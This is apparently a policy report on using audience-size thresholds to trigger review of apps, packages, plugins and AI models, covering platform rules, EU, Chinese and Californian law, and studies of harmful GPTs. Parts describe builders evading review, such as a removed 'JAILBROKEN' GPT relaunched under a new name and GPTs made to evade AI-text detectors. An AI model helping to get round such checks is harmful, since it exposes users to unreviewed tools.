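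These two-factor login rules protect accounts but do not check code. GitHub (2021) distinguished malware that attackers publish through stolen accounts from malware they publish through their own. Takeovers of important packages were less common but could affect far more people. Login rules do not stop attackers from publishing malware through their own accounts, because attackers can set up two-factor login too. The rules can also fail to prevent takeovers. In March 2026, an attacker tricked the lead maintainer of Axios, a popular npm package, into installing malware during a fake online meeting, then published malicious versions of the package (Solar Designer, *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, 2026). The maintainer had two-factor login turned on, according to Datadog.

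PyPI soon dropped its popularity threshold. In May 2023 it announced that everyone who maintained a project would need two-factor login by the end of the year. Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, explained that a programmer's computer may run code from hundreds of packages, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of them (PyPI, 2023). If the victim also maintains packages, the attacker can then attack those too. Stufft accepted that an attacker could reach far more people through the most downloaded project than through the least downloaded one.

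Suppose a package has only 200 users, but one of them maintains another package with a million users. An attacker who takes over the small package may be able to reach the large one through it. In the formula, n should include the larger package's users, multiplied by the chance that the attack spreads to them. Counting only the small package's downloads would leave out nearly all of that risk.

Stufft's other reasons concerned the burden of a wider rule. PyPI had worried that it would create more work for maintainers and more requests from people who had locked themselves out. By 2023, PyPI had more confidence in its system, had funding to hire a safety engineer, and expected many developers to need two-factor login for GitHub anyway. This is consistent with the break-even formula, in which a less burdensome check is worthwhile at a smaller audience. PyPI's rule took full effect on January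 1, 2024, when Fiedler (2024) announced in *2FA Required for PyPI* that all users needed two-factor login to upload files or manage projects.

GitHub has also tightened npm's rules regardless of a package's popularity. Some access tokens, which let automated systems act for a maintainer, could skip the second proof of identity. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) says these tokens can no longer change who maintains a package or create more tokens. GitHub plans to stop them from publishing packages directly, starting in January 2027.

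### What small developers object to

Many of the complaints are about identity documents. In *Bot verification with an ID is a huge issue*, a post on Discord's support forum, a developer argues that teenagers may have no ID and that sensible adults hesitate to send one to a company for a hobby. Discord accepts users from age 13 in many countries, but it verifies a bot only if someone aged 16 or over submits an ID. A 14-year-old whose bot becomes popular has to find an older sponsor, who must take ownership of the development team and keep it.

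Discord's *Bot Verification FAQ for Parents Legal Guardians and Other Sponsors* justifies the requirement by saying that a bot operating at scale should have a real person who can answer for it. Stripe handles the documents, and only a small number of Discord's security and legal staff can see the information. Discord says they use it for serious matters such as data breaches and illegal activity, not for ordinary spam. Discord deletes the information a year after the developer deletes the bot, because some misconduct is discovered late. These safeguards address some privacy concerns, but they don't help a teenager who has no willing sponsor.

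The post's author, whose own bot converts centimeters to inches, also objects to using a count at all. The bot uses no privileged intents and has a single permission. The author argues that it is as harmless in 10,000 servers as in 100, while a bot that can read messages and delete channels deserves a strict check. By this reasoning, the check should depend on what the artifact can do. Discord's 2026 rule partly follows this approach. The converter will never need a data review, however many users it has, but its owner still needs an ID to take it past 100 servers. The ID check wouldn't find any wrong answers the converter might give.

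The author also complains about delay, because a bot's popularity can fade while it waits for approval. The author estimates that only about 25 of the 100 servers an unverified bot is allowed will actively use it, because about half go to listing sites and people trying the bot out, and half of the rest forget they have it. Discord's new rule removes the delay for the data review but keeps the 100-server limit for unverified bots.

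PyPI met resistance even though it asked for no ID and gave out free security keys. Some developers chose to distribute their code elsewhere. Bitdefender reported that one developer deleted a popular project and republished it to remove the "critical" label. An attacker could do the same to reset a download count, which is another reason for a host to combine the counts of near-copies.

The campaign against Android verification is larger. Keep Android Open objects that developers must pay Google, accept its terms, hand over government ID and provide evidence of their signing key, even to share software that may never appear in Google's store. It also reports that F-Droid, a catalog of open-source Android apps, considers the plan an "existential threat". In an Android Authority poll that Keverenge cites, 82% of respondents said the new installation process was overkill or made Android less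 open. Readers of an Android news site probably include many of the people who install apps from outside the main stores, though they are not typical phone owners.

Google has responded with the limited account and the slower installation process. Users can still install an unregistered app if they wait a day, which answers the campaign's claim that there will be "no opt-out". Google's response doesn't fully answer the complaint that developers will need its approval to share an app with friends, because a limited account is still an account with Google and can't cover a club with 60 members. Google has also published a guide to registering apps that developers distribute through open-source catalogs.

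### Evidence of results

None of these platforms appears to have published figures showing whether its audience threshold reduced harm. Google reports how many installs come from registered apps, which measures compliance. Discord describes its procedure but does not report how many apps it has refused or how much misuse it has found.

PyPI publishes more data than the other platforms. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 52% of active users had phishing-resistant two-factor login. It also handled more than 2,000 malware reports during the year, 66% of them within four hours. These figures don't measure what its rule for popular projects achieved, because PyPI had replaced that rule with one for everyone by 2024.

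The security company ReversingLabs detected 1,575 instances of malware on PyPI in 2024 and 891 in 2025, a fall of 43%, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Malicious open-source packages overall rose by 73%, and npm accounted for 90% of the malicious activity. ReversingLabs attributes the fall on PyPI to mandatory two-factor login and trusted publishing, according to Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis*. Trusted publishing lets a project's build system upload new versions without a long-lived password or token that someone could steal.

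The login rule is a doubtful explanation, because it applied to everyone throughout both years. Trusted publishing may have helped if more projects adopted it in 2025. But neither measure stops attackers from uploading malware through their own accounts, and some may have moved to npm.

GitHub could run a better test by using its records from 2022 to compare how often attackers took over packages with slightly more than 500 dependents and packages with slightly fewer. The two groups should otherwise be much alike. Takeovers of important packages are uncommon, though, so even a large effect might be hard to detect.

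### What an app can do while it waits

A freeze on growth protects people who have not yet installed a harmful app, but it also holds back every harmless app in the queue. Google uses a freeze for sensitive data, as Discord did until June 2026. Discord now lets an app with privileged intents pass 10,000 users, grow for almost 90 days before its owner applies, and keep growing during the review, so a harmful app that spreads quickly can reach many people before anyone at Discord examines it.

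A freeze does less damage to honest developers if they can apply early. Discord's 2020 rule let developers apply once their bot was in 76 servers, so the developer of a slowly growing bot had time to get an answer before it reached 100. Google lets developers apply before they have any users. The table compares the rules, including the two registry rules as they stood in 2022.

| Rule | What the platform counts | Trigger | Check | Status while the check is pending |
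|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord, identity | Servers the app has joined | Growth past 100 | Owner's ID and other listed requirements | Cannot grow past 100 servers |
| Discord, privileged intents | Unique users who have access to the app | 10,000 | Justification for each kind of data, repeated yearly | Keeps its data and can grow, if the owner applies within 90 days |
| Google, sensitive and restricted permissions | People who grant unapproved permissions, over the project's life | Growth past 100 | Justification and, for restricted data, a demonstration video | Stays capped at 100, with a warning to users |
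| Google, security assessment for restricted data | Users, combined with permissions and other features | No published number | Outside assessment at least yearly, heavier in higher tiers | Stays capped at 100 during the first assessment |
| Android, limited accounts | Devices the developer shares apps with | Growth past 50 | Developer's identity and registration of each app | Stays limited to 50 devices |
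| npm, 2022 | Weekly downloads or dependents | More than 1 million downloads or 500 dependents | Two-factor login | Maintainer cannot make certain account changes |
| PyPI, 2022 | Downloads over six months | Top 1% of projects | Two-factor login | Maintainer cannot publish or modify the project |

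## Laws that use audience size as a trigger

Discord, Google and the code registries apply their thresholds to individual apps and packages. The EU, China and California also have audience thresholds in law, but these are based on the number of users of an AI model or an entire service. Even a popular skill or custom GPT on a large host therefore seldom crosses a legal threshold of its own.

### Business users and end-users in the EU AI Act

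The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks, and a systemic risk is one that could affect the EU's market or society on a large scale. The main test is training compute. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), the law presumes the model has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

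The Commission can also designate a model that it finds to have equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for this decision, and two of them concern reach. Point (f) is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Commission must presume that it does once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

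The presumption about business users is much weaker than the one about compute. A model above the compute threshold is classified as a systemic risk unless its provider convinces the Commission otherwise, whereas a model with 10,000 business users meets one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it. The provider doesn't have to notify anyone when its model reaches that number. Providers must include training compute in their technical documentation, but not the number of users.

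"Made available" is also a loose measure. If a cloud company with 30,000 registered business customers in the EU adds a model to its catalog, then on a literal reading the presumption applies from the first day, even if only 50 customers ever try the model.

It is unclear whether reach alone could justify designating a model as posing systemic risk. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The provider of a weak but very popular model could use that definition to challenge a designation. The Commission could reply that Article 51 lets it act on either equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

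The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal on July 24 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment left points (f) and (g) unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its reach. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over AI models on August 2, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

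### The Joint Research Centre's study of model reach

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how it could measure reach for this purpose. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot, but not people who read an AI-written article or have their mail sorted by an AI spam filter. The paper excludes indirect exposure because counting it would mean that the major models reach nearly every internet user.

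Some risks exist only because many people use the same model. A chatbot influences what its users read and frames subjects for them. A slight slant may hardly matter in one conversation, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. Examples of these risks are political bias, gender and racial stereotypes, a tilt toward American cultural norms, and misinformation on subjects such as climate change. Even a model that isn't especially capable can cause these problems, and its users don't need to have bad intentions.

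The authors expect these harms to be less severe than those of a model that helps someone build a weapon, but think they are almost certainly happening already. They also argue that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. That is reasonable for chatbots that slowly shape opinion, but less convincing for agents that act on their users' behalf, like the trading agents in the earlier example.

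A designation would help only if the resulting duties addressed these risks. Röttger and colleagues examined whether they would, using the third draft of the code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance. The draft focused on dangerous capabilities, and some of its measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, do little about bias. Most of the others were general enough to apply. For example, a provider could report tests for political bias alongside tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks.

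A company that runs a chatbot would measure a model's reach by counting the registered users who send the model more than N requests in a period, probably a month. N should be above one, to exclude people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users. Where people can use the chatbot without an account, the company would count internet addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

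Counting users is harder when a company sells access through a programming interface, or API, because one customer may be an app with a million users. Under the study's proposal, the company behind each app would also report its user count, and the authority would add up the reports for each model. Suppose 900,000 people in the EU use a model through one company's chatbot. A second company sells API access to the same model to 400 customers, one of which runs a tutoring app with 1.2 million users. The API count alone would add only 400 users to the chatbot's 900,000, but with the tutoring app's report the total comes to 2,100,400.

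Double counting might not be negligible when two popular apps use the same model, although Röttger and colleagues expect it to be. If 300,000 people in the example use both apps, the true number of users is about 1.8 million, so the total is about 17% too high. An error of that size could put a model over a threshold when its true audience is just below it, but it matters little for a model far above the threshold.

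The paper rejects public figures such as GitHub stars and downloads from Hugging Face, a large model hub, because they can't show how many people used a model in a given month, how many of those people were in the EU, or when use fell below a threshold again. Companies could also manipulate some of these figures. Surveys don't work well either, because people may know they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model answered them.

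The Commission would therefore need monthly figures from the companies that make models available. The study proposes two thresholds. Companies with more than a few thousand users in total would have to report, a rule expected to cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count toward systemic risk only when its combined users numbered in the millions. Because nobody yet knows how users are distributed among models, the study suggests collecting reports for several months before setting either number. It leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

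The study also leaves out people who run a model privately for themselves, since they are unlikely to affect whether the user count reaches a threshold in the millions. A hub for fine-tunes could not leave them out, because they may be most of its audience.

### China's repeat assessment for companion services

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. They could therefore cover a homework helper that also acts as a child's friend.

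Article 22 requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a service or adds a human-like feature. It must do so again when the service has at least 1 million registered users or at least 100,000 monthly active users. Both figures appear in the full translation of the adopted text in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) and in the Chinese summary by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. A major technical change or a risk to national security or the public interest also requires an assessment, regardless of audience size.

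Reaching either number is enough to require the further assessment. An app with 1.1 million registered accounts and only 20,000 active users needs it, and so does a new app with 150,000 accounts and 120,000 active users. An app with 900,000 accounts and 90,000 active users doesn't need it because it reaches neither number.

The assessment covers the same subjects each time, including training data, protection of children and older people, and how the service responds to users in crisis. It also covers the number and ages of users, how long they spend on the service, and how the provider handles complaints. At launch there is little or no data on use and complaints. By the time a companion app has 100,000 active users, its provider can see whether teenagers are spending five hours a day on it, so the repeat assessment can reveal problems that the first could not.

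Article 22 sets no deadline for the repeat assessment and does not require the service to stop growing in the meantime. Provincial regulators review the reports on paper once a year, and they can order a new assessment or inspect a provider that failed to do one. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessments and filings, and must act against apps that break the rules, for example by refusing to list them. The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that harm someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An order to shut down the service would be a much greater threat to a large provider.

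### The Digital Services Act and California's transparency law

The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its highest tier of duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in this tier as a search engine, along with Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as platforms. ChatGPT had a reported 159 million monthly users for the six months to March, about three and a half times the threshold (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

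ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They must assess and reduce the risks that they and their algorithms create for children, users' mental health and elections, among other things.

California's 2024 AI Transparency Act applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users, if people in California can use it. The text doesn't require those million users to be Californians. A covered provider must put hidden markers in its system's images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer the public a free tool for detecting the system's output. These duties were to begin on January 1, 2026, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed them to August 2, 2026.

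Starting in January 2027, AB 853 also requires social media platforms, search engines and similar services with more than 2 million monthly users to show people the origin data embedded in content. From the same date, sites that offer model weights or source code for download may not knowingly provide a generative system that lacks the required markers. That ban has no audience threshold for the site, so it could affect a small hub for fine-tunes.

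| Law | What it applies to | Audience threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | A general-purpose model | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | The Commission presumes high market impact, one criterion for designation |
| China's human-like AI rules | A companion service | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | The provider repeats its safety assessment |
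| EU Digital Services Act | A platform or search engine | 45 million monthly users in the EU | The service takes on extra duties after designation |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A generative AI system | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | The provider's duties under the act begin |

### Why a shared artifact usually falls outside these laws

Suppose a teacher's Latin tutor, built as a custom GPT, gains 2 million users. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to the model that runs the tutor, which OpenAI provides. The tutor's EU users also count toward ChatGPT's total under the Digital Services Act, but that total was already far above the law's threshold of 45 million. The tutor's growth therefore creates no new duty under either law for the teacher or OpenAI.

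OpenAI might have to consider popular artifacts in its risk assessment for ChatGPT. But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is unclear how much of the assessment must cover plugins that other people publish there. Even in a thorough assessment, OpenAI could examine plugins as a group without testing any particular one.

A fine-tune is more likely to come under the AI Act, because it is itself a model or changes one. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. A hobbyist's add-on for watercolors uses a tiny fraction of that, so the law doesn't treat the hobbyist as a provider of a general-purpose model, even if the add-on becomes popular.

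In China, whether a growing audience triggers a new assessment may depend on how the builder distributes the artifact. Suppose a companion character attracts 150,000 monthly users. If its creator releases it as a separate app, the app is over the threshold and needs the repeat assessment. If the creator publishes it on a platform with 10 million users, the platform is probably the provider and has already passed the threshold, so the character's growth doesn't trigger another assessment. The risk to the character's users is much the same in both cases. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticizes the rules for leaving it unclear whom they regulate, and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

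California's wording may be broader, since it covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system. A builder whose image-making GPT has more than a million monthly users might qualify, but could argue that OpenAI produced the system and the GPT only configures it. The act can also affect much smaller builders through contracts. A covered provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the hidden markers working, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled them.

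None of the four audience thresholds would make a host look more closely at an artifact because it had become popular. A host that wants such a rule has to write its own, as Discord did. Other rules can apply to an artifact because of what people use it for. For example, the AI Act has separate requirements for systems that screen job applicants, regardless of the number of users.

### Starting obligations and adding to them

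Under California's act, all of a provider's obligations begin at the same threshold, so a provider with 900,000 monthly users has none and one with 1.1 million has them all. This spares small developers the expense of a public detection tool, which would also be required only for large audiences under the break-even formula.

The EU and Chinese thresholds mostly add to duties that already apply. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. A systemic-risk designation adds adversarial testing, incident reports and stronger security. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms of any size must let people report illegal content, and only the very large ones must also assess systemic risks. A Chinese companion service needs an assessment before it has any users.

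When a large audience adds to a provider's existing duties, the regulator may already know the provider and have an earlier report to compare with the new one. When a provider has no duties until it reaches a threshold, the regulator may not know the provider exists until it is large, and has to rely on the provider to notice that it has crossed the threshold. Providers near the threshold also have more reason to undercount their users or split a service in two, because staying below it lets them avoid every duty, not just the additional ones.

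The disadvantage is that even the smallest provider has to do some work. An automated scan would take a new builder almost no effort, but China requires much the same assessment at launch as it does later. A student whose companion app has 30 users therefore has to do nearly all the work from the beginning.

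## The view that everything public should be reviewed first

The oldest alternative to basing review on audience size extends China's launch rule for companion services to every public AI tool and model. The host checks each one before strangers can find it, even if few ever do.

One argument for reviewing everything first is fairness to early users. The break-even formula adds up harm across an audience, but each person's risk doesn't depend on how many others have installed the same skill. In the earlier example, each user's expected loss was 20 cents whether the skill had 40 users or 40,000. If the host reviews only skills with more than 4,200 users, and the review catches 60% of harmful ones, the expected loss falls to 8 cents for people who install those skills and stays at 20 cents for everyone else. Someone who needs a skill for a rare disease or a minority language gets less protection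 because few people share that need.

Attackers who know the threshold can also keep each audience below it, as in the earlier example of 200 small malicious skills. Adding up a publisher's audiences prevents this only if the host can tell that several accounts belong to the same person, which is much easier if everyone has to prove their identity before publishing anything.

Automation has made it cheap to check everything at least once. In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues ran an automated policy test on 782 custom GPTs for $10.06, or about 1.3 cents each. They estimated that a five-minute human check would cost about $1.25 in wages.

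Supporters of reach-dependent review can accept an automated scan of everything public, since the scan's break-even audience is below one user. The two sides disagree about whether an artifact with 30 users that passes the scan also needs an identity check, a set of tests and review by a person, and whether it must stay out of the store until it has had them.

### Apple's App Review

Apple's App Store is the best-known store that reviews everything. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app and Apple scans each one for malware. In 2025 Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions and rejected 2,093,244, or 23%, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. These figures count submissions, and developers may submit the same app several times. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection.

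Apple's review workload grew by about 18% in 2025, from the roughly 7.7 million submissions AppleInsider reported for 2024. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) attributes the increase to AI development tools. Apple uses machine learning to find suspicious patterns, compare similar apps and flag risky changes, which leaves its human reviewers more time for difficult cases.

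Much of Apple's review work is quality control. About 65% of the rejected submissions broke rules in the "Performance" section of the guidelines, which covers crashes, missing information and misleading descriptions, while only 7% broke rules in the "Safety" section. The 7% figure understates the protection users get, because Apple puts its privacy rules in another section and cited privacy violations in more than 443,000 submissions. It also rejected over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Still, an AI host that wants only to prevent harm could review far less than Apple does.

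Apple removed 166,899 apps from the App Store in 2025, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a cleanup of outdated apps. The fraudulent apps had all passed review at least once. Some may have been harmless at the time, since Apple reports removing nearly 59,000 apps that were changed after approval to commit financial fraud. Apple doesn't publish an estimate of how many harmful apps its reviewers miss, so these figures can't show what share they catch.

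Apple reviews test versions more lightly through its TestFlight service. According to Apple's *TestFlight Overview*, a developer can invite up to 100 people with access to the developer's account and up to 10,000 outside testers. The developer can recruit outsiders by email or with a public link, which Apple's *Beta testing made simple with TestFlight* suggests posting on social media. Apple must approve the first version before outsiders can test it. Later versions may not need a full review, though Apple wants developers to submit significant updates. Each version expires after 90 days.

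Apple's system also depends partly on reach, because a developer who wants more than 10,000 outside users has to pass the full review. But Apple does its first check before any outside tester gets the app, whereas Discord reviews an app's access to data only after the app reaches 10,000 users. The early check seems to stop many risky apps. In 2025, Apple blocked more than 2.5 million TestFlight submissions over fraud or security concerns, more than it rejected from the store for all reasons.

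An AI host could similarly let a builder share a new skill with a few thousand strangers after a scan and an identity check. The trial would expire after a few months unless the skill passed a full review. This would give early users some protection without making every experiment wait for a human reviewer.

### OpenAI's plugin review, step by step

OpenAI reviews every plugin before it enters the public directory. Suppose that in August 2026 a bookshop wanted to publish a plugin that checks its stock and places orders through an MCP server. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, the shop would first have to verify its identity as a business. Reviewers would compare the verified name with the plugin's website, support contact, privacy policy and terms. The shop would also have to place a code on the server's web domain to prove that it controlled the domain.

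OpenAI then ran an automated scan, which connected to the server and recorded each tool's name, description and labels for what it could do. The shop could label its stock search as read-only, but not its ordering tool. If orders couldn't be undone, the shop also had to label the ordering tool as destructive. If the plugin contained skills, OpenAI scanned them for security risks such as sensitive information, unnecessary requests for access and unsafe instructions. A skill that failed this scan could block the submission.

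The shop then supplied at least five positive test cases and three negative ones. In a positive case, a user might ask whether the shop has a paperback of *Middlemarch*, and the plugin should return the price and the number in stock. In a negative case, a user might ask for another customer's order history, and the plugin should refuse. The shop had to state the expected result of each test and give reviewers a demonstration account for running the tests. OpenAI has since published what appears to be a newer procedure, in which the developer uploads the whole plugin as one file and fixes any problems the automated checks find before submitting it for review.

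The developer chooses these tests, so they are better at finding broken plugins than dishonest ones. The plugin could still pass all eight tests even if the shop's server copied every customer's address to a data broker.

According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI "may perform automated scans or manual reviews" of a submission, so a person may not examine every plugin. Common reasons for rejection include a server that reviewers can't reach, tests that give the wrong results, inaccurate tool labels, and personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention. A rejected developer learns which checks failed and can fix the problem or appeal by email. After approval, the developer decides when to publish. OpenAI continues to check the server's tools and may remove a plugin that later breaks the rules.

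A plugin's server that only one person or one workspace will use doesn't need public review. OpenAI directs its developers to a custom MCP connection instead. A company's administrator can also import a collection of plugins from GitHub. According to OpenAI, the import adds every valid plugin without requiring separate approval for each, and daily updates can add more. A company can therefore give 20,000 employees a plugin that OpenAI hasn't reviewed, while a public plugin for a dozen people needs approval. This is defensible if the administrator examines each plugin, but the automatic updates make it easy to skip that check.

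Approval also doesn't bring a plugin much of an audience. People can open an approved plugin through a direct link or find it by searching for its name. It appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it for "enhanced distribution", which can also include ChatGPT suggesting it to users. Few plugins get this when first published, and developers can't request it. OpenAI bases the choice on "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction".

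OpenAI's documentation mentions no additional safety check at this stage, and its "Verified" badge is about quality rather than safety. A heavier check here would take little work, because OpenAI chooses which plugins to promote, so it knows in advance which ones are about to gain a large audience, and there are few of them. It could have a person test each one before promoting it, as Snap does with videos. That would combine universal review with review based on reach, and OpenAI wouldn't have to forecast popularity. It wouldn't cover plugins that spread through links on other sites.

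### What got through review in the GPT Store

OpenAI also used automated and human review to keep harmful GPTs out of the GPT Store. Several groups of researchers have estimated the share of GPTs in the store that are harmful despite this review, and their estimates range from less than 1% to more than half.

The highest estimate for harmful or forbidden behavior comes from Rodriguez and colleagues. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" to find GPTs in three areas covered by OpenAI's rules, which prohibited GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, violations of other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. They used GPT-4o to write five direct requests for each GPT, based on its description, and then to judge the answers against a more detailed version of the rules. A GPT failed if even one answer broke them. GPT-4o's judgments almost always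 matched a researcher's own labels on 40 examples.

Of the 782 GPTs, 58.7% failed. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The five-request test is strict, since a GPT that breaks a rule in 10% of its answers has a 41% chance of failing.

Most of the failures had little to do with what the builders had done. The researchers put 688 of the sets of requests to GPT-4 without any customization. It failed on 348 (91%) of the 382 sets on which the custom GPTs had failed. For example, one widely used GPT meant to search and summarize documents wrote a complete university essay when asked, as plain ChatGPT often would. Reviewing GPTs one at a time is an inefficient way to deal with such behavior, because OpenAI could change it in all of them by changing the model.

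The romantic GPTs are stronger evidence against OpenAI's review. Many had names or descriptions that openly offered a girlfriend or boyfriend, so a reviewer could have rejected them without testing them. Some also linked to outside services that advertised similar chatbots.

In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues looked for GPTs that openly advertised misuse. Between March and October 2024, they searched the store every two weeks for 10,000 common English words and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested prompts for signs of 11 kinds of misuse, including fraud, malware and hate speech. Two researchers then checked the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs and both agreed that 2,051 of them, or 0.27% of all the GPTs collected, were misused.

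This is a low estimate, because a GPT with an innocent description wouldn't be counted. In a separate scan of web addresses, the researchers found 446 GPTs that displayed domains that security tools had labeled malicious. Some of these GPTs posed as legitimate trading platforms. Renaming a removed GPT could be enough to get it back into the store. OpenAI removed "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" around the end of July 2024, and on August 3 its builder created a new GPT called "Vortex GPT".

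Reviewing only GPTs above a popularity threshold, rather than all of them, would probably have missed most of the 2,051 misused GPTs in Shen and colleagues' data. These GPTs had an average of 361 conversations each, or about 740,000 in total. One of them, which rewrote AI-generated text to evade detectors, accounted for about 300,000 conversations, and a threshold would have brought it to OpenAI's attention. The other 2,050 averaged only about 215 conversations each, but together they accounted for about 60% of the total. One builder had made 97 of the GPTs in four hours, all for evading AI detectors.

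*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of violation. From a set of 343,122 GPTs from 2024, the researchers selected 5,286 that could send data to outside servers and whose technical descriptions listed that data in a usable form. A trained classifier identified which items were personal, such as email addresses or whole conversations. Software then checked whether each GPT's privacy policy mentioned those items.

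Only 15% of the GPTs had complete policies. Another 42.7% disclosed some of the data or described it vaguely, and 37.9% had a missing, unusable or irrelevant policy. The remaining policies weren't in English. The 15% figure overstates how well GPTs disclosed the personal data they sent, because 753 of the 792 GPTs with complete policies sent none that the researchers could identify. Only 39 sent personal data and disclosed all of it.

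A GPT can fail this test without harming anyone. For example, a weather GPT that sends a user's city to a forecasting service fails if its policy doesn't mention location. More worryingly, the researchers found 1,831 GPTs that collected whole conversations, and only 0.5% of them acknowledged it. The researchers copied one such design using their own server, which received the user's full message, including personal details, even though the instructions asked the GPT to remove names.

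OpenAI required these GPTs to link to a valid privacy policy, and software can easily detect a dead link or a policy that belongs to an unrelated organization. So part of the problem was that OpenAI didn't enforce a simple rule. OpenAI now lists undisclosed personal data as a common reason for rejecting plugins in review, which suggests that it checks more closely than before.

In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) covered 786,036 apps in six stores, including the GPT Store. They found that 15,996 of them, about 2%, generated harmful content such as hate speech or extremism. The table shows how much the results depend on where researchers looked and what they counted.

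| Study | Artifacts examined | What counted as a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 GPTs from keyword searches in three areas | At least one of five answers broke a policy | 58.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 GPTs from searches for common words | Name, description or suggested prompts showed misuse | 0.27% |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 5,286 GPTs that could send data to outside servers | Privacy policy was missing or incomplete | 80.6% |
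| Hou and colleagues | 786,036 apps in six stores | App generated harmful content | 2.0% |

The 58.7% and 0.27% figures are compatible. Rodriguez and colleagues searched where they expected violations and tested what GPTs would do, while Shen and colleagues searched broadly and counted what GPTs advertised. Their rules also differed, since Shen and colleagues didn't include romantic companionship in the misuse they looked for.

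OpenAI's responses also differed. Within two weeks, it removed 1,316 of the first 1,804 GPTs that Shen and colleagues reported. When Rodriguez and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI asked them to submit a form for each GPT, and only seven of the GPTs were gone two weeks later. The difference may be partly administrative, but it is also consistent with OpenAI considering many of the violations that Rodriguez and colleagues found minor.

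None of the four studies can show how effective the review was, because none of them counted the submissions that stores turned away. Suppose that 1% of the GPTs submitted were open misuse and OpenAI stopped about three-quarters of them. Roughly the same 0.27% would remain as if only 0.3% of submissions were misuse and OpenAI stopped a tenth of them. To measure the catch rate, researchers have to submit bad artifacts themselves. In 2020, researchers submitted Alexa voice apps that deliberately broke Amazon's rules, and Amazon certified all of them. Amazon's process then was weaker than a good automated scan is now, but the result shows that a store can require certification for every app and still stop very little.

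### Delay and cost

Universal review makes every builder wait, including the great majority whose work is harmless. This is a more serious problem on some hosts than on others. Apple reviews an average of 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours, according to *App Review*, and a developer can request a faster review to fix a critical bug. Apple can also approve a bug fix that has other problems and let the developer address them in the next version, unless the problems raise legal or safety concerns.

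OpenAI gives no estimate of how long a plugin review takes and refuses requests to speed one up. In a forum thread about its first plugin store, *Has anyone else’s plugin been escalated to OpenAI Trust and Safety team?*, one developer reported waiting two weeks for a review, then more than a week longer after OpenAI passed the plugin to its safety team. That is one person's experience of a store that has since closed, but with a wait that long, a skill tied to an election or a tax deadline could come out too late. A limited beta release would help because the builder could reach some users during the wait.

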